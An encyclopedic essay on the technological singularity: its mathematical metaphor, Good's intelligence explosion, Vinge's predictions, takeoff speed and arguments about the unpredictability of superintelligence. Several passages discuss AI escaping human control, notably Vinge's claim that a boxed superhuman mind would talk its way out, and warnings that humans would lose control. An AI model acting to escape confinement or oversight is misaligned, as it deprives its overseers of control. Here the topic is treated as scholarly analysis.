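# The technological singularity as a discontinuity: fast takeoff, points of no return and incomprehensible superintelligence

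## What "the singularity" has meant since the 1950s

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition that would fundamentally change human affairs. Most versions tie it to the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the phrase in the early 1980s, though the comparison behind it is older. Writers have never agreed on what makes the event a singularity. Some use the word for any period of very fast technical progress, while others mean a break in history. Both groups took the word from mathematics and physics, where it has a narrower meaning.

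### Singularities and event horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or loses some regularity that it has everywhere nearby. The usual example is 1/x, which is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. If x is the time left before some date, 1/x becomes a growth curve that would reach infinity on that date. Exponential growth has no such date, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite in any given year.

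A mathematical singularity need not involve infinity. The function |x|, which removes the minus sign from a negative number, equals zero at zero, but its graph has a corner there and the slope jumps from −1 to 1. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives only the narrower meaning, an equation whose graph veers off towards infinity. Vinge (2005), in notes for a conference talk, explained the name using the broader meaning, a place where "some regularity property is lost" and where nothing necessarily becomes infinite. The common objection that nothing in the physical world grows for ever therefore does not apply to his usage, though it may apply to other people's.

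The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity, a concept from Einstein's general theory of relativity, as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. By the most widely accepted test, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path on which a particle would run out of spacetime after a finite time on its own clock. Physicists still lack an entirely satisfactory strict definition, and they disagree about what singularities signify. Many think the theory itself fails at that point. Futurists borrowed this last interpretation, although such a failure is primarily a fact about the model.

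An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from within which nothing, not even light, can escape. General relativity still works there, and someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. The singularity lies further in. The two ideas are separate enough that Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem on gravitational collapse, which shows that some paths through spacetime must end, does not involve an event horizon.

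Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, explained the two parts of a black hole separately and then put the unknowable future "beyond the imagined event horizon". People outside an event horizon cannot see in, which suggests a future that cannot be forecast, and people inside cannot come back out, which suggests a point of no return. Much of the later confusion comes from writers who say "singularity" but mean one of these properties of the horizon.

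### Von Neumann's remark

The first known use of "singularity" for technological change appears in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

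This is weak evidence for a theory. Ulam gave neither a date nor von Neumann's exact words, and he did not explain why human affairs could not go on. He also did not mention machines that outthink people. In the sentence just before it, he reported von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

Ulam and von Neumann may have meant "essential singularity" in its mathematical sense. The function 1/x has a milder kind of singularity at zero, where its size grows without limit. The function e^(1/x), with x ranging over the complex numbers, has an essential singularity at zero. However small a region you take around that point, the function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it approaches neither a single value nor infinity. Ulam did not say whether they meant this or only "fundamental". On the next page he compared von Neumann's way of forecasting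 from history to "analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. That technique fails at a singular point, but Ulam drew no connection between the two passages. He recorded that von Neumann's forecasts were mostly right about the approach and course of the Second World War, but wrong about the calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely straight after it.

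### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, added machines to the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

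He also considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Later writers called both arrangements recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the AI that carries out the next round of improving. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that translated languages and wrote uninspired music, but he thought this unlikely.

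Later writers usually quote the version from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he expected it to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to speculate about the machines after that, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

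In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later filled in the steps. He argues that a machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. If each does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

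The weak point in Good's argument is the word "explosion". His reasoning supports a continuing increase in intelligence, but the speed and size of the steps need separate support. A sequence can increase at every step and still stay below a limit: 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on never reaches 200. Each generation might also take longer to build than the one before. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, an assumption that Chalmers makes openly but defers defending. His own version cautiously claims that superintelligence will follow "soon after" machines pass the human level, subject to what he calls defeaters (disasters, lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention). By "soon" he means within decades, though he thought "within years" was also reasonable and noted that some people would say days.

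Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and much of the dispute about the singularity is about how long that transition would take.

One argument for a very short takeoff relies on faster computers rather than greater intelligence. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose human-level AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years. At each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times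 what it was at the start, where t is the number of years elapsed. This is the 1/x curve again, with its infinity at year four. Chalmers notes that physical law rules out the infinity, but he thinks the process might still go far beyond human capacity before it reached a limit.

Chalmers uses the example to separate three meanings of "singularity". The strict one is this divergence to infinity. A loose one covers any ever faster technological change with unpredictable results, which is close to what Ulam reported. He takes the core sense to be the intelligence explosion that Good described without using the word, whether or not it diverges to infinity.

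### Vinge's singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction that tried to get the technology right. According to a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, when it struck him that things would be very different very soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be in some sense unknowable.

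In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, predicting a turn in history as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Strictly, a black hole's horizon is what hides its centre from outsiders, so he was already mixing the metaphors of horizon and singularity. As evidence he cited the trouble his fellow writers were having. He said they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that to set a story more than a century ahead they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress and keep the world intelligible.

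He explored the problem in stories that Brand summarises. Characters who were sealed out of time emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. In the surviving records, innovations that once took years arrive in months and then in days, until the records stop. The characters call this event the Singularity and describe it as a point where "extrapolation breaks down" and any model that could replace it is too hard for them to understand.

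Vinge made the full argument ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge described four routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depended largely on hardware, and its steady improvement was his main reason for offering a date. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005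 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

Vinge used an analogy from evolution to explain why progress should speed up so much. Natural selection tests a design by letting the animal live or die. People can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran the trials much faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The analogy makes a large change plausible, but it doesn't show how fast the change would be, and the essay gives no single figure. In one place he writes of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and in another he asks what happens a month or two, or a day or two, after the arrival.

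Vinge gave firmer figures in later notes. His 2003 comments, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), described a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff of decades or perhaps more than a century. By 2005, the figures were perhaps less than 100 hours for a hard takeoff and years for a soft one.

He did not think the event was certain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. If so, computers might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress could stall before they matched it. In the 2003 comments he decided that software was the stronger objection. Perhaps a program's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that every tenfold improvement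 in the machine brings the same small gain.

Vinge was sure that if the singularity could happen, it would, because automation gives too great an advantage in trade and war for a ban to hold. He also did not expect anyone to be able to confine the resulting intelligence. A person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would, he argued, talk their way out within some years of their own time. That captive is only a fast human, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He thought a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight, and he suspected that humans stand in the same relation to strong superhumanity.

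Vinge differed from his predecessors on this point. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, which without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He thought Good had described the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which is that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) reduced his definition to two sentences. People create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Events after that are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

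### Four properties in one event

Vinge's singularity combines several claims that need not go together. One is unpredictability: forecasts made beforehand carry little or no information about what comes after. Another is abruptness, a transition too short for anyone to respond. His runaway "beyond any hope of control" adds irreversibility, meaning that people who want to prevent or undo the outcome no longer can. The dog and the flatworm illustrate incomprehensibility, the claim that people could not understand the new minds even with the results in front of them.

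These properties can each occur without the others. Extinction is permanent even when it takes centuries. Anyone can understand how a roulette wheel works, but nobody can predict where the ball will land. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing what caused them. Rival definitions of the singularity differ mainly in which property they treat as essential. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools. One of these, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is based on accelerating change and does not require a discontinuity.

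## Why define the singularity as a break rather than a trend?

A trend is easier to measure, because we can plot computing power against time but have no data on a future break. Writers who still prefer to define the singularity as a break usually argue that this definition identifies a definite event, fits the borrowed metaphor, marks the point where extrapolation stops working, or warns people to act beforehand. These arguments all have some merit, but none shows that a singularity must be sudden.

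### The case for a break

If the singularity is defined as a break, people can ask whether it has happened yet. An exponential trend has no distinct moment to ask about, because its curve has the same shape throughout. If a quantity doubles every year, next decade's graph is this decade's graph with every number multiplied by 1,024. The online essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* objects to the word "singularity" for this reason, arguing that exponential curves have no singular points, so a period of exponential growth does not contain a singularity.

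Gradual versions of the idea have this problem. In a 1998 discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, Vinge described a "gentle" scenario called Metaman, in which people and their machines slowly grow into a single superorganism. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this version had already happened centuries earlier.

But a singularity can be an event even if the trend leading to it is smooth. If machine ability rises steadily and human ability stays the same, there is a first day on which machines are ahead. Yudkowsky's comparison of an intelligence explosion with a nuclear chain reaction gives another example. Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size. One improvement then produces ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and above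 1 it has no limit. The average could rise slowly for decades and still pass 1 at a particular moment, though perhaps nobody would notice at the time.

The mathematical metaphor gives more direct support for defining the singularity as a break. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge said he liked the word for "the idea of a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. Kurzweil, who treats the singularity as a matter of accelerating change, also appeals to mathematics. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he speculates that an intelligence able to spread into other universes could exceed any specific finite level, and says that this is exactly true of mathematical singularities. The comparison is too loose, because a quantity that grows by one unit a year also eventually exceeds any finite level. The curve 1/x differs because it passes every level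 before a fixed date.

The word "singularity" therefore fits a break better than a trend, but the metaphor leaves open whether the break is in the world or in the model. PBS's *Are singularities real?* gives the example of a stream of water breaking apart. The usual theory of fluids has a singularity there, but atomic physics could in principle describe the separation atom by atom. The singularity comes from applying fluid theory at distances too short for it. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, concludes that when a prediction leads to division by zero, we can infer only that new laws or regularities will set in.

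Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that a growth model may fit the past and present well even if it later runs to infinity. The infinity probably means that factors missing from the model will become important near that date. He gives the example of world population, which various researchers fitted to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite time. Population has not followed that curve since about 1970. The infinity was a good sign that the trend would end, but it did not indicate that growth would then slow.

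Vinge also used the break to mark the limit of extrapolation, in 1993 calling the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". But forecasts often fail without any break. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that chaotic systems amplify every uncertainty, so predicting the weather fifty years ahead would require infinitely detailed knowledge of the present. Undecidability, which physicists have found in some quantum and classical systems, limits prediction even for someone with perfect knowledge. A break can also be predictable. A demolition crew knows to the minute when a tower will fall, while someone with only a graph of the tower's height over the past fifty years would expect it to stay up.

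Whether extrapolation fails therefore depends partly on who is extrapolating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) made this objection in *Re: Black Goo*, a post to the same mailing list. He pointed out that if a singularity is the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless, a single meaningful prediction about what came after would mean that no singularity had occurred for him, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the upheaval itself.

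The remaining reason is practical. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that once superintelligent AI has emerged, it will probably be too late to react because humans will no longer be in control, so any correction has to come beforehand.

The advice to act early depends more on irreversibility than on speed. People have the same reason to do so against a slow change they can never undo, and much less reason to fear a sudden fault they can repair the next morning. Speed matters because it removes the chance to make corrections along the way. Vinge said in a 2005 talk that a hard takeoff would have no obvious precursors and would give about as much warning as an avalanche or an earthquake, so it may be impossible to plan for rationally. If he is right, people who wait for clear signs before preparing will be too late. But this is a reason to find out whether the change would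 be sudden and permanent, and a definition cannot settle that. Defining the singularity as irreversible leaves open whether the event people expect is a singularity.

### Four kinds of discontinuity

"Discontinuity" also means different things in these arguments. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that such a hypothesis should include a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He takes the scheme from Eden, Steinhart and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which describes the singularity itself more loosely as "an event or phase". The scheme separates the shape of a curve from its effect on people. A smooth rise in machine ability could overturn human affairs, and a sudden rise in something unimportant would change very little. A break in the curve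 itself can mean any of the following.

A **jump in value** occurs when a quantity moves from one level to another without passing through the levels in between, as a bank balance does when a salary arrives.

In a **jump in growth rate**, a quantity still passes through every level but starts to grow much faster. If it used to double every ten years and now doubles every year, its graph has a corner where the change occurs. The economist Robin Hanson, as summarised by Sandberg, found a similar pattern in estimates of world output over the past two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting economy, every 909 years in the farming economy and every 6.3 years in the industrial economy. Each shift took less time than the old economy needed to double, though for the move from hunting to farming that only means less than about 224,000 years. If a shift of this kind counts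 as a singularity, several have already happened.

"Singularity" can mean growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The standard example is the curve 1/x. Sandberg lists this among the term's meanings but adds that few people, if any, think it plausible for real progress.

**A smooth curve too steep to follow.** Nothing breaks in the mathematical sense, but the change is over before an observer can respond.

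People easily mistake a steep curve for a jump when they measure it too rarely. Suppose an index of machine capability stays at 1 for three and a half years, then doubles every ten hours for a hundred hours, roughly the length of Vinge's hard takeoff, and levels off at 1,024. Yearly readings taken on 31 December would be 1, 1, 1 and 1,024, which looks like a jump. Hourly readings would never rise by more than 7.2 per cent from one to the next, and with readings every second the steps would be too small to notice.

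A true jump still shows up as a single step however often you measure it, as when a salary reaches a bank balance. Real measurements always have gaps between them, so no finite set of readings can prove that a change was a true jump. The distinction often matters little in practice, because a committee that meets once a month will miss the whole rise whether it was a jump or just very fast. For planning, it is more useful to compare the length of the transition with the time people need to respond. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, treats the speed of a takeoff and its continuity as related but separate. A takeoff can be continuous and still become extremely fast, and one that includes a sudden jump could take decades overall if machines reached human level overnight and then made little progress for a generation.

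The choice of scale can also create an apparent break. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year. People are bad at noticing differences between minds well below their own level, so the intelligence they perceive grows exponentially. If the underlying score rises from 1 to 10 over ten yearly readings, and perceived intelligence is *e* raised to that score, observers see about 3 in the first year, 8,103 in the ninth and 22,026 in the tenth. They report a surge, although progress never sped up. Sandberg calls this a linear singularity. Because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, two people could watch the same machines and disagree about whether a surge had occurred.

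### Which property is essential?

In 1998 Hanson tried to define the singularity precisely by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the concept for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, and Vinge replied.

Bostrom divided the concept into three claims: technological progress will become extremely fast (verticality), minds far beyond the human level will exist (superintelligence), and people cannot know what comes afterwards (unpredictability). He thought Vinge believed all three, but he could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true but people could predict the result, the definition would determine whether there had been no singularity, or there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would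 not misunderstand one another. He regretted that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition.

Vinge partly answered the question by describing verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. A soft takeoff therefore counts as a singularity for Vinge, though he thought a very hard one more likely. Total unpredictability also seems unnecessary, since "less understandable" allows for some understanding. He never said how much less understandable progress had to be, so Bostrom's case remains undecided.

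Hanson found this unsatisfying and concluded, in the mailing-list discussion that followed, that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In another post, he argued that Vinge's view differed from a widely accepted one essentially in timing, since most people already granted that such changes were possible over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years. Hanson's complaint was reasonable, because Vinge's definition left out his most disputable claim, which was also the one critics most wanted him to defend.

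In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, Yudkowsky gave each of his three schools of thought on the singularity a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but should expect more because advances in technology speed up later advances. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which let forecasters say with fair precision when AI will arrive. The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky associated with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as smart could know what such a mind would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion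 school, which Yudkowsky traced to Good and placed himself in, holds that smarter minds can produce still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one other, and that the process surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, under which nobody can predict a world run by such minds. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will keep the pace set by human engineers after machines have taken over the work. A third conflict, which Yudkowsky did not spell out, is between the strong intelligence-explosion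 and event-horizon claims. Predicting that smarter-than-human minds will rapidly improve themselves means predicting what they will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim.

A forecaster can use a trend to estimate when smarter-than-human machines will arrive and still expect the trend to break once they do. Vinge did this in 1993 when he based his dates on hardware progress. A forecaster contradicts this view only by extending the trend past the break.

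Yudkowsky also thought that most other definitions of the singularity lacked "separate premises and conclusions". His example was an old Extropian FAQ, which defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. This identifies an event clearly, but he asked what made the moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. The same questions apply to a break. "Capability will jump" is only a description until someone says what would cause the jump or what it would change. This demand is too strict for definitions in general, since economists usefully date recessions by rules that contain no theory of why recessions happen, but it is fair to make it of anyone who wants the singularity to guide action.

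Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature. Besides the ideas Yudkowsky discussed, they include self-improving technology in general, the emergence of superintelligence by any route, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and infinite progress. He thought the main groupings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, and credited Bostrom with noticing them first. Any of the nine might be local or global, depending on whether one small group pulls ahead or the whole economy changes. It might also be fast or slow, on timescales ranging from those of computers to those of history. He also found confusion over whether the important thing was the event, its uniqueness, the process that produced it or the broad historical trend.

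His survey also shows that the definition affects what counts as evidence. Many researchers have fitted curves to long records of population, output and invention. Sandberg points out that this work assumes the singularity will grow out of a large process already under way. Centuries of data, whether they show accelerating or smooth growth, probably cannot support or refute a singularity defined as a break, such as an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

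### Properties that come apart

Abruptness, irreversibility and incomprehensibility come apart in everyday cases too.

| Case | Abrupt? | Irreversible? | Too complex for one person to understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city loses power until engineers fix a fault | Yes | No | No |
| Miners use up a coal seam over a century | No | Yes | No |
| Engineers develop the Boeing 747 | No | No | Yes |
| A crew demolishes a tower | Yes | Yes | No |

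The example of the aircraft comes from Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, who had heard that no one person can fully understand a 747. Its designers spent years on it, and airlines can ground it whenever they like. It is a weak example of incomprehensibility, because a large enough team does understand it. Vinge meant minds that no human team could understand, and nobody has an example of one. But even that stronger idea doesn't require such minds to arrive quickly or to be impossible to switch off.

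The properties might still occur together for some other reason. People who have only a few hours to respond may miss their chance to reverse a change, and people who do not understand a system may be unable to repair it. Sandberg thinks the elements would probably, but not necessarily, occur in parallel. How closely they are linked affects the chance of getting all three. Suppose each property has a 50 per cent chance of occurring. The chance of all three is 12.5 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if a single cause would produce all of them or none. It can never exceed the chance of the least likely property, so adding a property to the definition either lowers the probability of a singularity or leaves it unchanged.

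Some writers have responded by dropping the word. Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'" in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. AISafety.info reports that people who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, no longer use the term much. They are more likely to ask how fast a takeoff would be and whether it would be continuous.

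## The singularity as the limit of prediction

Vinge ran into this limit as a fiction writer before he argued for it. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists had raised with the help of a computer. The more important sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge tried to write something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a site about mathematics and AI alignment, reproduces Vinge's account of the attempt.

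In 1993 Vinge wrote that his fellow science fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead and thought that only posthumans would build galactic empires. Vinge had come to think that this was true even of interplanetary empires.

Writing a superhuman character requires more detail than forecasting does, though. Campbell's author would have had to supply the character's thoughts and choices one by one, while a demographer can forecast a country's population without being able to describe a single resident's day. Writers' difficulty is good evidence that people cannot imagine a superhuman mind from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can say nothing about its effects.

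Vinge's claim that "our models must be discarded" applies to more than fiction. Historians and economists have fitted all their models to a world in which humans did the thinking. Yudkowsky (2007) based the event-horizon school's core claim on the same fact, that human brains have produced all social and technological progress for the last hundred thousand years. These models might still work for nonhuman inventors, but nobody has any data on whether they would.

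### Faster minds and better minds

How far the models fail depends on whether the mind that replaces ours is weakly superhuman (a human-like mind run faster) or strongly superhuman (a better kind of mind). Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

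Speed alone would make a mind hard to predict. A mind running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought every 32 seconds. Vinge supposed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it about 57,000 years of thought. A human could have taken each step in its reasoning, so people with the records and enough patience could follow it afterwards. They could hardly have predicted it, though, since nobody can predict the next 57,000 years of human thought.

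Vinge suggested that a dog's mind would not reach a human insight however long it ran at high speed, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired it first. In his view, then, the important difference lies in how a mind is built. A human trying to forecast the actions of a strongly superhuman mind might be in the position of the unimproved dog, and extra time would not help.

His own essay nevertheless makes some fairly specific predictions about what would follow the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. He also expected them to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He based these predictions on what computers can already do with data, which suggests that some present knowledge would still apply.

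### The argument from predicting a smarter agent

The 1993 essay describes the wall more than it argues for it. The argument that Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge's school is easiest to follow in chess:

1. A machine plays chess better than you do.
2. Suppose you could predict each of its moves before it made them.
3. You could then make those moves yourself, and you would play as well as the machine.
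4. This contradicts the starting point, so you cannot predict all its moves.
5. The choices of superintelligent machines will shape the future after they arrive, so nobody less intelligent can predict that future.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the first four steps as an impossibility proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" forecast each action an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

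The words "precisely and consistently" limit what Yampolskiy has proved. Someone who cannot predict every decision will get at least one wrong, but may get the rest right. If a chess player has a 95 per cent chance of guessing each of a machine's moves, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, and on average the player gets two wrong. Those two moves may win the machine the game, so the player can predict very well and still lose. The proof is therefore compatible with very good forecasts. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance, and describes his result as a general limit on how much better.

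The proof also assumes that anyone who can match a machine's decisions is equally intelligent, which holds only if they work the decisions out unaided. If the machine honestly announces its plans, or an engineer runs an exact copy on the same inputs a day earlier, people can know its choices in advance without being any smarter. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". In a comment on that page, a reader objected that a person could use paper to work through the calculations of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. This is true in principle, but the game would be over long before the person finished. If a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, a person checking one position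 a second without rest would need about 570 years to check them all.

The principle also requires a domain where superior play is possible. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child.

Yampolskiy supports his case with results from computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some non-trivial way, such as producing a given output. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. But both also apply to unintelligent programs, so they cannot explain why superintelligence in particular would mark a break. They also leave room for predictions about large-scale behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found that even some irreducible cellular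 automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules) become predictable if you model only the larger pattern.

The argument is therefore weakest in the move from step four to step five, because uncertainty about a machine's individual choices does not necessarily imply uncertainty about where those choices lead.

### Knowing the outcome without the moves

Yudkowsky makes this reply in the most detail in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, which is about what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell them apart by their moves. In any given position, he would predict the same move for both players, the best one he could find. Yet he expects Kasparov to beat Mr. G, and a loss or a draw would count against his belief that Kasparov is better.

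He compares this to being a passenger in an unfamiliar city while a friend drives him to the airport. At each junction he has no idea whether the car will turn or go straight on, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. This prediction is unusual because it gives the destination but none of the turns on the way. By contrast, if a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, you can say that it will be heads up after a hundred minutes without imagining each step, but the same rule also gives its position after 37. To predict arrival at the airport, you don't even need to know where the journey starts, only that the friend wants to get there, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city.

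As a program becomes more capable, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. A thought experiment on the same page shows that beliefs about the moves are separate from beliefs about the result. In a chess game against Deep Blue, you assign a probability to every legal move at each of its turns. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecasts for any single turn are the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

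You also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program makes it. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has probably found something you missed and expect to do worse, whereas you assume the same move by RandomBlue is a blunder. You lack the computing power to follow every line of play to its end, so you can't derive the result of the game from the probabilities you assign to each move, and your confidence in Deep Blue comes from knowing how it chooses its moves.

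Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs, and suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. Vingean uncertainty also creates difficulty for this rule, because surprise depends on what you are trying to predict. Suppose you give each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance and give the machine a 99 per cent chance of winning. Learning which move it made brings log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of surprise, while learning that it won brings −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits. A win by a still stronger machine would be even less surprising, although the gap in intelligence had grown.

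How much of this carries over from chess to history depends on how well people can predict the machine's goal. The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. According to LessWrong's page on the *event horizon thesis*, people who can predict a superintelligence's goals can also predict that it will probably achieve them, by whatever method. Without that knowledge, they can predict little about what the world will look like, even if the machine will probably achieve its goals.

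Arbital argues that even then we could make some predictions. Someone who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. But an agent that wants energy could treat the people living near the power source in almost any way.

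Someone who knew that a superintelligence would succeed in curing a disease would still not know what else it would do along the way. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. His proof still matters here, because the harm would come from the individual actions that a less intelligent observer cannot reliably foresee.

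### What goals, economics and physics still rule out

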